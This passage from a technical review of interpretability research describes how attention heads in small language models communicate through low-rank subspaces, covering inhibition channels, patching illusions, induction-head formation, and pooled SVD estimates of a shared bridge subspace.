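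The component scores can also reveal previously unknown links. Starting from component 7.9.6, Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the indirect object circuit from the weights alone, although they judged this by eye from plots. The highest-scoring link into the queries of 9.9 came from 8.3.0, a component that earlier studies of the circuit had not identified. Head 8.3 seems to pick out plausible continuations. After "I am reading the", about 35% of its attention went to an earlier noun such as "book", but only about 5% went to a noun that didn't fit the verb. Yet the task didn't use this link, even though it was the strongest in the weights, since deleting 8.3.0 barely affected how 9.9 chose between names. Adding a large multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the stream raised 9.9's attention to the relevant word only from 9% to 12% on average, with inconsistent results across examples.

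### Deleting components and steering with them

To test whether the model uses a component, Merullo and colleagues set its singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's output and value matrices from the remaining components, and ran the edited model on the indirect object task. They measured an "inhibition score", which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name, and ranges from −1 to 1.

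Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally cut the inhibition score by 7–14%, though editing head 7.3 alone had little effect. The drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of the 256 components in the four inhibition heads, and the other three heads still carried the signal.

The reverse experiment is more informative. Keeping only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head reduced the average inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest gain reduced it to 0.04. A head's strongest output is therefore not necessarily the one that a particular later head uses. But the four highest-scoring components preserved less than half of the inhibition, so other directions must also contribute.

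To find out what the signal encodes, the researchers took 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first, and replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of one component's output direction. With 8.10.1, negative multiples made 9.9 avoid the first name and positive multiples made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names, so the signal must encode the position to avoid rather than the name. Random heads and unrelated components didn't have this effect. Moving along a diagonal in the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, at the position of either name, also changed which name 9.9 avoided.

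A smaller check on Pythia-160M gave similar results. Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, 6.6, which affected mover head 9.5 mainly through a single component. Adding that component to earlier training checkpoints strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting the component weakened it.

### A three-dimensional index for lists

Two names need only two settings of a position signal, so Merullo and colleagues devised the Laundry List task to see what happens with more items. A prompt lists $N$ objects to buy, then lists all but one of them again in shuffled order, and the model has to supply the missing one. For example, after "a cup, a pencil and a bowl" and then "the bowl, the cup and the", the answer is "pencil". The researchers wrote 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small's accuracy falls as lists get longer, and it has a strong bias towards the last object. Pythia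 and OPT models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also get worse, though more slowly. The researchers didn't check whether those models use the same mechanism.

Scaling one inhibition component could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. The researchers therefore varied the leading components of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, over 21 values each from −100 to 100, and ran every prompt with all 9,261 combinations. Plotting which object 9.9 attended to most gave a three-dimensional map with a region for the first object, a region for the last, and wedges between them for the others. Each additional object added a wedge, but at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to fragment.

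To test whether the map affected the model's answers, the researchers moved the three components into the region for the correct object. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

This intervention uses the position of the correct answer, so the model couldn't solve the task this way by itself. But it shows that head 9.9 can respond to a richer position signal than the inhibition heads normally send. Merullo and colleagues attribute the model's failures partly to crowding in this space and partly to the model not being able to move around it well. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the unmodified model gets 36% of three-object lists wrong even though the map for three objects is tidy. On short lists, the more likely problem is that the earlier heads don't write the right signal.

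### The subspace patching illusion

Intervening on a subspace can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how subspace patching can do this by activating a previously inactive pathway. In subspace patching, a researcher runs the model on one input but replaces the part of its activation inside a subspace with the corresponding part from another input.

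Their example is a tiny network that copies its input $x$ by computing a hidden vector $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputting $2h_2 + h_3$. The signal travels through $h_3$. The coordinate $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The coordinate $h_2$ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose the network receives $x = 1$, and a researcher patches in values from a run with $x = 3$. The hidden vectors are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$. Patching $h_1$ alone gives $(3, 0, 1)$, and the output is still 1. Patching $h_2$ alone changes nothing, since it is zero in both runs. But consider the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two vectors differ by $2/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds

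$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1, 0).$$

The patched vector is $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, as if the input had been 3. The disconnected coordinate supplies the difference between the inputs, which the patch transfers to the dormant coordinate. A researcher who saw only the result might conclude that $v$ carries the signal, although $v$ is perpendicular to the coordinate that does.

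Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to search for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that, when patched, would make the model rank the wrong name above the right one. This layer contributes almost nothing to the task, and at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output, so the search had many disconnected directions to use. The search succeeded even when they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

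They report two metrics. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name the patch removes. It is 0% if the patch has no effect and exceeds 100% if the average preference reverses. Interchange accuracy is the share of cases in which the model predicts the wrong name after the patch. The table also includes a later result from Merullo and colleagues.

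| Patch | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, only the part name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream direction that most shifts name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
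| Inhibition channel (Merullo and colleagues) | 97.5% | 35% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, as expected from the illusion. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when the researchers restrict it to what the name movers can read. They argue that patches to the stream are less prone to the illusion because every earlier component adds its output to the stream, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch.

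Merullo and colleagues address the concern about their own channel by patching it between sentences that differ only in name order, which gives the figures in the last row. They compare these with −8% and 0%, which they call a baseline, and with 111.5% and 45.1%. But the baseline comes from patching the whole MLP layer, so it doesn't show how well an illusory direction can do. The 46.7% and 4.2% for the direction in the MLP would be a fairer comparison. The inhibition channel does much better than that too, though a large effect alone can't rule out an illusion.

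Other evidence makes an illusion unlikely here. Wang and colleagues had already shown with path patching that the inhibition heads as a whole affect the name movers, whereas the MLP layer had no such effect. Merullo and colleagues also chose their components from the weights instead of searching for directions with a large effect, and deleting those components weakened the inhibition. A more direct check would remove the part of the channel that name movers ignore and test whether the patch still works.

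### Tracing an attention score upstream

Merullo and colleagues started from links that earlier research had found. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, instead start from a single instance of a head attending to a token and look for the signals that caused it. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the goal as finding the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

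Their method has three steps. They start with "relative attention", the score for the attended position $j$ minus the average score for the other positions. Subtracting the average matters because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Then they split this quantity using the SVD of the head's QK matrix, $W_{QK} = \sum_k s_k u_k v_k^\top$. Ignoring the constant $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$, relative attention is

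$$\sum_k s_k\, (u_k^\top x_i)\, \big(v_k^\top (x_j - \bar{x})\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average stream vector at the other positions. They keep the smallest set of terms that adds up to at least the total. Finally, since $x_i$ and $x_j$ are sums of earlier outputs, they divide those terms among the components that wrote them and again keep the smallest sufficient set. Repeating this for each earlier head gives a circuit for one prompt after a single run of the model.

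Restricting the search to a few singular vectors makes a large difference. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, searched upstream from name mover 9.9. The search gave high scores to many heads and didn't reveal the known links until it used singular vectors, which made inhibition head 8.6 stand out.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, found that one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for relative attention in the Pythia-160M heads that perform the indirect object task. This count can be misleading because some vectors contribute negatively. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1, −2 and −3, they sum to 4, so the largest is enough by itself even though others are also large. By a sparsity measure based on absolute values, which avoids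 this problem, relative attention became concentrated in fewer contributions as training progressed. The trend disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but left the singular values unchanged, so a few large singular values can't explain it.

The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so strong signals make up for small gains in a real model. This agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found when they kept only the strongest component of each inhibition head.

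### Why singular vectors might be the right directions

The SVD always produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the model uses perpendicular ones. If a head responded to two signals whose directions were 60 degrees apart, its singular vectors could be mixtures of the two, and neither singular vector would correspond to anything the model represents.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella studied this in a toy model with directly observable features, which are directions representing separate properties of the input. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while a single attention head learned to attend when one feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head had one large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along those two features. The two features also became perpendicular to all the others, which made them easier to store without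 interference. With 20 pairs of features in a 50-dimensional model, all the pairs still lined up with singular vectors.

They also prove that, for a single pair, the head's singular vectors are the two features adjusted for correlations with other features:

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1.$$

Here $x_1$ is the query feature, $y_1$ is the key feature, and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how the query and key features spread over the space. If they spread evenly, the singular vectors match the features exactly. When the researchers made the spread about as uneven as in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This result supports using singular vectors as candidate channels, but the theory covers only one head, so it doesn't predict whether several heads that respond to the same feature will have the same singular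 vector.

### Larger models and different prompts

Merullo and colleagues couldn't cleanly compute query and key composition in models with rotary position embeddings. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this problem by applying the rotation to the stream vectors before the QK matrix acts on them. Each head then has one QK matrix and one set of singular vectors. The analysis still depends on position, because a given singular vector corresponds to different directions of the original stream at different positions.

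The ACC++ method treats every combination of an earlier component and a singular vector as a possible signal. It ranks these signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. Most of the signals it finds use a single singular vector. It also produces much smaller circuits than the 2025 method. On the indirect object task, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Many of the connections that the older method reported were evidently unnecessary for the attention it was used to explain.

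Narrow channels therefore aren't unique to GPT-2 small, but they may be harder to understand in other models. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description matched text that activated the signal better than it matched random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. It isn't clear that size explains the difference, because only three models were tested and they differ in other ways too. Gemma-2 2B is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

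The same head can receive different signals on different prompts. In GPT-2 small, Franco, Rohr and colleagues compared sentences where the correct name comes first with sentences where it comes second. Many signals were the same, but those reaching the queries of head 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity. The researchers interpret this as evidence of two mechanisms. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and when it comes first, the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure. But the position signal that Merullo and colleagues found should also give a negative cosine, because opposite ends of one line correspond to the two names. The two signals could therefore travel through the same channel with opposite signs.

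Results across languages are harder to explain with a change of sign. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same heads but partly different signals. The circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. The same heads can therefore communicate through different directions depending on the input, and finding one channel between two heads doesn't rule out others.

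### From pairs to groups

The inhibition heads and name movers are the best place to test whether pairwise channels form a shared subspace, because several inhibition heads send the same kind of signal to several name movers. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream at first seems to be such a subspace. Several inhibition heads write to it, several name movers respond to it, and patching it makes the model choose the wrong name in about three-quarters of cases.

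A signal with only two values can't show whether heads share a direction. Suppose one inhibition head writes $a$ or $-a$ depending on the order of the names, and another writes $b$ or $-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. The stream receives either $a + b$ or $-(a + b)$. Patching along the single direction $a + b$ switches the whole signal, even though the two heads have no direction in common. Likewise, a direction that shifts the combined attention of three name movers could be a sum of three separate directions, one read by each head.

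The Laundry List results are some evidence that the inhibition heads write in different directions. If the leading components of 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 all had the same output direction, varying them together would only move the residual stream along one line, and the experiment would not have produced a three-dimensional map. But the directions may differ only slightly, or the larger combined range of the three components may have helped 9.9 reach the middle objects. Merullo and colleagues don't report the angles between the three output directions, which would be easy to compute from the weights. One could also test whether the heads effectively share a channel by replacing one head's component with another's, rescaled to the same size, and checking whether 9.9 still avoids the same position.

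More direct evidence of common directions comes from a different kind of signal. Franco and Crovella report "control signals" that produce attention sinks, positions that absorb a head's attention when it has nothing more relevant to attend to. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella describe some of the singular vectors behind these signals as nearly identical across several heads, and the 2025 paper concludes that attention heads are coordinated to a surprising degree across the model. This goes beyond separate channels between pairs, but many heads could respond to the same sink signal without exchanging any information about the text. Common directions of this kind therefore don't show that heads with different functions use one subspace to pass on what they have computed.

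## How matching subspaces form when a small transformer learns to copy

Studying a finished model can show that two heads are aligned, but not how they became aligned. To watch the alignment form, Song and colleagues trained a very small transformer from scratch to copy repeated text. They posted the work as a preprint in August 2024 and published it in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025.

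### The copying task

Each training sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. The researchers draw a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens, put it into the sequence twice, and fill the remaining positions with random tokens. All tokens follow a power-law distribution, so a few are common and most are rare. Only the second copy is predictable from earlier tokens. Everywhere else, a model can do no better than guess a common token.

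The model has two attention layers with one head each, a 64-dimensional stream, rotary position embeddings and no MLPs. It trains on 50 new sequences at every step. Because each layer has only one head, the head's internal vector has as many dimensions as the stream, unlike in GPT-2, so the OV and QK matrices can have full rank. The full read and write subspaces could therefore both be the entire stream, so "matching subspaces" here means that the strongest directions of the two matrices line up.

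The researchers tested the model on 5,000 sequences like those used in training and 5,000 out-of-distribution sequences, in which the repeated segment has 25 tokens and all tokens are equally common. They left out the first few tokens of the second copy, where the model can't yet detect the repeat.

The out-of-distribution test is a fairly mild change from training. All 64 tokens also occur in training, though the rare ones occur much less often than in the test. The distance between the two copies is 25 to 38 tokens in the test, within the training range of 10 to 53. Guessing common tokens doesn't work in the test, because all 64 tokens are equally likely and a guess is right only one time in 64.

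### Deriving the copying circuit

Take the induction circuit's example, in which A has just reappeared and the model has to find the B that followed it earlier. Write $e_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$, and ignore layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. If the layer-one head always attends one position back, the stream after it is

$$x_i = e_i + W_{OV}\, e_{i-1}.$$

Each position now holds its own token and a transformed version of the token before it. Of the four terms in the layer-two head's attention score, the one for key composition, $e_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV} e_{j-1}$, compares the current token with the token before position $j$. At B's position, both of these are A. For the head to find B whatever A is, every token $a$ should score higher against itself than against any other token $b$:

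$$e_a^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_a > e_a^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_b.$$

In the simplest solution, $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ is a positive multiple of the identity matrix, which is the pattern the diagonal score detects. This works because, among vectors of equal length, a vector has its largest dot product with itself. The solution treats all tokens alike, which helps explain why a model that learns it can handle a new token distribution.

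The other three terms must not outweigh this one. If $W_{QK}$ were itself a multiple of the identity, for example, the term $e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j$, which compares the current token with the token at position $j$, would direct attention to the earlier A instead of B. The layer-one head therefore has to write the previous token in a different form from the original, and the layer-two head has to undo that change when it compares tokens.

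For example, suppose the stream has four dimensions and tokens use only the first two coordinates, with A at $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and B at $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. The layer-one head copies the previous token's first two coordinates into the last two, so when B follows A, B's position holds $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. The layer-two head compares the first two coordinates of the current position with the last two coordinates of earlier positions. When A appears again, it scores 1 against B's position, as it should. The product $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ is the identity on the first two coordinates and zero on the rest, although neither matrix looks like the identity. The plane of the last two coordinates is the matching subspace, because the layer-one head writes only there and the layer-two head's keys read only from there.

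Song and colleagues' model is too small for this arrangement. Its 64-dimensional residual stream can't hold 64 perpendicular token directions and a separate copy of each, so the product can only be approximately a multiple of the identity on token content.

Once the layer-two head finds B, its own OV matrix must pass on B's content in a form that the output layer turns into a prediction of B. The measures of alignment between the two heads don't cover this step.

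A one-layer model has no earlier head to supply the $e_{j-1}$ term. Song and colleagues trained one for 20,000 steps, and it learned only how common each token was. It still predicted the power-law distribution on test sequences where all tokens were equally common.

### The transition near step 2,000

The two-layer model learned in two phases. At first, like the one-layer model, it learned to guess common tokens, which slightly lowered its error on familiar sequences but not its out-of-distribution error. Around step 2,000, after about 100,000 sequences, both errors dropped sharply. The out-of-distribution error ended up lower than the error on familiar sequences, which Song and colleagues attribute to the longer repeated segment giving a stronger signal.

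The diagonal score and the subspace matching score between the two heads jumped at the same time. Before the transition, the leading directions of $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ were about as well aligned as in a randomly initialised model. After training, the layer-one head attended mostly to the previous position, even on random tokens. For the layer-two head, the researchers measured how often a token's highest score under $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ was with itself, which is the condition derived above.

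An error rate can fall suddenly even when a model improves gradually, because it depends only on whether the model's top guess is right. But the diagonal score has no such right-or-wrong cutoff and it jumped too, so the abruptness isn't just an artefact of counting errors.

The result held under several variations. Error also fell sharply with MLPs added, and with four layers of four heads or eight layers of eight heads. The scores changed little when the QK matrix was taken for distances of 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens instead of zero. The researchers also varied the number of leading directions in the matching score from 5 to 20. Smaller numbers are more informative because, by the earlier formula for random subspaces, the chance level in a 64-dimensional stream is about 0.54 with 5 directions and 0.93 with 20.

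The matching scores and the accuracy rose together, but this correlation doesn't show that matching subspaces caused the model to generalise. The derivation does give a reason to expect a causal link, since a model with one head per layer has few other ways to copy. But it only requires $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ to match tokens with themselves, not to do so in a few dimensions. Song and colleagues conclude that the matching depends on low-dimensional principal subspaces, but a high matching score could also arise if the heads used those ten directions along with many others. Deleting everything outside the ten directions and testing whether this small model could still copy would settle the question. To test the causal claim, one could penalise alignment between the two heads during training and see whether copying still emerged.

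### Too few distinct segments

In another experiment, the researchers drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool instead of generating new ones each time. The model took longer to generalise with 750 segments in the pool than with 1,000. With fewer than about 740, it didn't generalise well within 20,000 steps. It could still do well on familiar sequences by memorising the segments, especially when the pool was small.

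With a pool of 100, the alignment measures looked very different from those of the model that generalised. When the researchers gave this memorising model an out-of-distribution sequence, both of its heads attended a constant distance back, wherever the repeat was. This makes sense if the model recognised a segment from its last few tokens and recalled the rest from its weights, because it would then not need to find the earlier copy.

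These results strengthen the connection between alignment and generalisation, because changing the training data changed both, but they still don't show which one produces the other. They also don't establish 740 as a general threshold, because that figure applies to one vocabulary, one model and one training length. Learning was already slowing as the pool shrank towards 750, so a slightly smaller pool might have worked with more training.

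### Coupling and avoidance in Pythia

Wang looked for similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available training checkpoints. He counted pairs of heads whose composition score was at least two standard deviations above chance ("super-coupled") or at least two below it ("avoidant"). The subspaces of an avoidant pair are closer to perpendicular than random orientation would normally make them. The table gives the shares of super-coupled and avoidant pairs, in that order, for each kind of composition.

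| Model | Training step | Keys | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| Pythia-160M | 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 66% / 8% | 22% / 45% |
| Pythia-160M | 16,000 | 58% / 22% | 71% / 15% | 25% / 56% |
| Pythia-160M | 143,000 | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,000 | 79% / 0% | 84% / 0% | 56% / 0% |
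| Pythia-2.8B | 4,000 | 80% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 46% / 9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 143,000 | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |

Most key and query pairs were already coupled above chance by step 1,000, but none were avoidant yet. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and mostly kept growing after that. Value composition in the smaller model was a partial exception, with 7% of its pairs avoidant by step 1,000, up from 2% at the start.

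This early coupling probably differs from the alignment in the copying model, because it involves most pairs of heads, far more than could belong to an induction circuit. It more likely arises because many heads quickly come to use the same few prominent directions of the stream, though Wang's counts can't confirm this. As training continued, the share of super-coupled key and query pairs fell in both models. In Pythia-160M, the pairs that remained super-coupled were more strongly coupled, with the median key score rising from 4 to 7 standard deviations above chance. That would fit a change from general alignment to more selective connections.

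The timing can't be compared more closely because one step of the copying experiment covers 3,200 tokens, while Pythia uses far larger batches. Wang also reports no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, so it's unclear from his figures whether coupling rose suddenly or gradually.

Song and colleagues measured nothing equivalent to avoidance, but the copying circuit shows why it might be useful. A head that looks for the previous token's content has to ignore other content at the same position, and it can do this by reading along directions perpendicular to that other content. Wang leaves open why avoidance is most common in value composition, where it affects 50–65% of pairs in each of the seven trained models he examined.

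### What later theory explains

Song and colleagues say they have no explanation for why the shared subspace emerges during training. Later work on induction heads explains parts of the process.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain why the matching matrix should look like the identity. Their model sees a list of $N$ items, each followed by a label, and then has to give the label of one of the items. They assume that the weights start at zero, and that the items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them leaves the data distribution unchanged. If $G$ is the average gradient of a block of weights that compares items with items, then

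$$E\, G\, E^\top = G$$

for every rotation or reflection $E$. Reversing the sign of one coordinate reverses the off-diagonal entries in its row and column, so those entries must be zero. Swapping two coordinates swaps their diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. The gradient is therefore a multiple of the identity at every step, and so is the block.

Muşat and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that only 19 numbers can change during training, however large the model is. In experiments, only three became large. One makes each label's position attend to the item before it, one matches the final item against the items retrieved this way, and one outputs the label. The induction head emerged slightly faster when the researchers let only these three numbers change. In this simplified model, these three changes, which include matching between the layers, are therefore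 sufficient for copying, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

The three numbers grow in a fixed order, from the output back to the input:

1. The output weight grows first. Even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the correct label. This takes time proportional to $N$.
2. The matching weight comes next. An untrained layer-one head averages over all the earlier positions, so each label's position already contains a faint trace of its item. The trace is weaker in longer lists, and this stage takes time proportional to $N^2$.
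3. The previous-token weight grows last, but quickly, because the rest of the circuit is already in place.

Song and colleagues' model might not follow this order exactly. Its weights start at random values, and common tokens have more influence on training than rare ones, so the symmetry argument holds only approximately. One could check the order by comparing when the diagonal score and the layer-one head's attention to the previous token start to rise.

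*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) addresses why the transition is sudden. It describes two small biases early in training, one towards attending to the previous position and the other towards matching the current token. These biases grow slowly until the model reaches a steep drop in the loss, caused by the softmax, and then the induction head forms rapidly.

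Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study only the previous-token half of the circuit. They train a single attention layer to output the preceding token at each position, and calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the number of training sequences. With softmax attention, uniform attention and previous-token attention are competing solutions, and the more probable one switches abruptly from uniform to previous-token at about 300 sequences in their example. Without the softmax, attention becomes uniform and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. They also point out that a formula for learning time, such as one proportional to $N^2$, doesn't show whether the change is a true jump or is fast but continuous.

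Their result concerns the amount of data, not training time, so it doesn't directly explain the transition at step 2,000. It doesn't explain the 740-segment threshold either, because the alternative to copying in that experiment was memorising segments, not attending uniformly.

These theories don't explain how two heads learn to use the same directions, which is the most important step in forming a shared subspace. Muşat and colleagues' simplified model has no value matrix, and it places each head's output in separate coordinates instead of adding it to a common vector. The layer-one head's output is therefore always in a fixed place where the layer-two head can read it. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries other information, and training has to align the directions the first head writes to with those the second head reads from.

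The chain rule suggests how they could do this. Let $G$ now be the change to the product $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ that would reduce the loss fastest. Gradient descent then changes the two matrices in proportion to

$$\Delta W_{QK} \propto G\, W_{OV}^\top, \qquad \Delta W_{OV} \propto W_{QK}^\top\, G.$$

The change to $W_{QK}$ makes the later head read more along directions that the earlier head already writes to, especially the strongest ones. The change to $W_{OV}$ makes the earlier head write more along directions that the later head already reads. A small accidental overlap at the start of training can therefore reinforce itself. Song and colleagues also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. This should help, because writing output that no later component reads requires larger weights without reducing the loss.

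This account is rough because real models train the query and key matrices separately and the optimiser rescales the gradients. It also doesn't predict whether a group of heads will end up sharing one subspace. Training should push induction heads that depend on the same previous-token head towards that head's output directions, but induction heads that depend on different previous-token heads could just as easily end up with different directions.

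## Pooled singular value decomposition and the common bridge subspace

In a large language model, the previous-token heads and the induction heads are both spread over many layers, so a match between one writer and one reader, as in the small copying model, can't fully explain how the two groups connect. Song and colleagues propose the common bridge representation hypothesis, that a single low-dimensional subspace connects them. They suggest that when a task requires heads to work in sequence, the relevant earlier heads all write their intermediate results to this subspace, and the relevant later heads all do their matching there.

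### The ideal case as an equation

In the first version of their paper, Song and colleagues stated the hypothesis only in words. A later version adds an equation for the ideal case, which must hold for every relevant earlier head $j$ and every relevant later head $k$:

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathrm{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \mathrm{span}(W_{QK,k}^\top).$$

The middle term is the write subspace of head $j$. The last term is the row space of the later head's QK matrix, the directions its keys respond to. The equation therefore requires the later heads' keys to read everything the earlier heads write and nothing else. The four-dimensional copying example satisfies it exactly, with the plane of the last two coordinates as $\mathcal{V}$.

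Song and colleagues don't expect trained models to satisfy the equation exactly. A head in GPT-2 small normally writes in 64 dimensions, so an exact match would require all the previous-token heads to have the same 64-dimensional write subspace. A weaker version would require $\mathcal{V}$ to lie inside each head's subspace, so each head could also use other directions. $\mathcal{V}$ would still be a bridge, and this version seems more realistic because Elhage and colleagues found induction heads that read from more than one kind of earlier head.

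The equation also covers only key composition. For query composition, the later head's term would be the column space of its QK matrix, and for value composition it would be the row space of its OV matrix. The main chain of the indirect object circuit uses query and value composition, so the equation doesn't describe it, although the researchers present the hypothesis as general and also test it on that task.

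### The shared-spike model

Statisticians use the term "spiked" for a matrix that consists of noise plus a few strong directions. Song and colleagues suggest that the relevant heads all contain the same spike:

$$W_{OV,j} = V U^\top + \text{noise}, \qquad W_{QK,k} = U V^\top + \text{noise}.$$

Both $U$ and $V$ have $d$ rows and $r$ perpendicular columns of length one, and the columns of $V$ span the bridge subspace. An earlier head takes the part of the previous token's vector that lies along $U$ and writes it along $V$. A later head takes the part of the current token's vector that lies along $U$ and compares it with what it finds along $V$ at earlier positions. Without the noise, the product of the two matrices is

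$$W_{QK,k} W_{OV,j} = U V^\top V U^\top = U U^\top,$$

which leaves an $r$-dimensional part of the token's content unchanged and discards the rest. The product has a diagonal score of about $\sqrt{r}$, or 7 for a 50-dimensional bridge.

This model is stricter than the equation because it requires heads to encode content the same way, as well as write it to the same subspace. Suppose two previous-token heads write to the same subspace, but one first rotates the content within it. Both heads satisfy the equation, but an induction head tuned to the unrotated version would fail to match tokens with their rotated copies in the other head's output.

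### Estimating the subspace

The researchers estimate $\mathcal{V}$ from a model's weights in four steps:

1. Rank all heads by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens, to find candidate previous-token heads and induction heads.
2. Compute the diagonal score for pairs of candidates, drop every pair that scores below 2.3, and keep at most ten heads of each kind from the pairs that remain.
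3. Stack the QK matrices of the $K$ remaining induction heads vertically, which gives a matrix $S$ with $Kd$ rows and $d$ columns.
4. Take the $r$ right singular vectors of $S$ with the largest singular values as the columns of $V$.

Zhong, a coauthor of the paper, calls this procedure pooled SVD in the slides *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?* (2025). The paper writes the stack as a row of matrices, which gives right singular vectors with $Kd$ entries, too many to fit the residual stream. Anyone repeating the calculation should stack the matrices vertically instead.

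The right singular vectors of $S$ are the eigenvectors of

$$S^\top S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{QK,k}^\top W_{QK,k}.$$

For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top S^\top S\, v = \sum_k \lVert W_{QK,k}\, v \rVert^2$, which is the total squared gain that the heads' keys give to $v$. Pooled SVD therefore picks the direction with the largest total, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest, and so on. The first $r$ directions span the best common $r$-dimensional compression of the heads, because no other subspace of that size preserves more of their total squared gain.

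The shared-spike model explains why pooling might work better than examining heads one by one. With $K$ heads in the stack, the gain along shared directions grows in proportion to $K$, while random variation in the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. By standard results on spiked matrices, pooling ten heads makes a shared direction detectable at about a third of the squared gain it would need in a single head. Real heads don't fit the model neatly, because what an induction head reads outside the shared directions isn't random noise.

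The SVD is computed without the earlier heads' OV matrices, so $V$ estimates the subspace that induction heads read from. The evidence that previous-token heads write to this subspace comes from the diagonal and matching scores. Across ten models, Song and colleagues found higher scores between the top ten previous-token heads and the top ten induction heads than between random pairs.

The screening step's cutoff of 2.3 is far above chance, since diagonal scores for randomly oriented heads in GPT-2 small have a standard deviation of only about 0.04. But it is well below the ideal score for a 50-dimensional bridge, and a product that preserved only five or six dimensions would pass. The screening also favours the hypothesis, because it drops heads that communicate in ways the diagonal score doesn't detect. The table lists the remaining heads and the value of $r$ for each model.

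| Model | $r$ | Induction heads (layers) | Previous-token heads (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50 | 10 (5–9) | 10 (1–9) |
| GPT-2 XL | 80 | 10 (13–22) | 10 (9–16) |
| Llama2-7B | 200 | 10 (6–11) | 4 (5–15) |
| Gemma-7B | 150 | 7 (5–21) | 9 (1–19) |
| Gemma2-9B | 170 | 10 (5–34) | 10 (3–27) |
| Falcon-7B | 220 | 10 (5) | 1 (3) |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 6 (12 and 18) | 2 (11 and 17) |
| OLMo-7B | 200 | 6 (2–27) | 9 (1–26) |
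| Llama3-8B | 200 | 10 (5–16) | 8 (1–25) |
| Pythia-7B | 200 | 10 (4–8) | 7 (3–14) |

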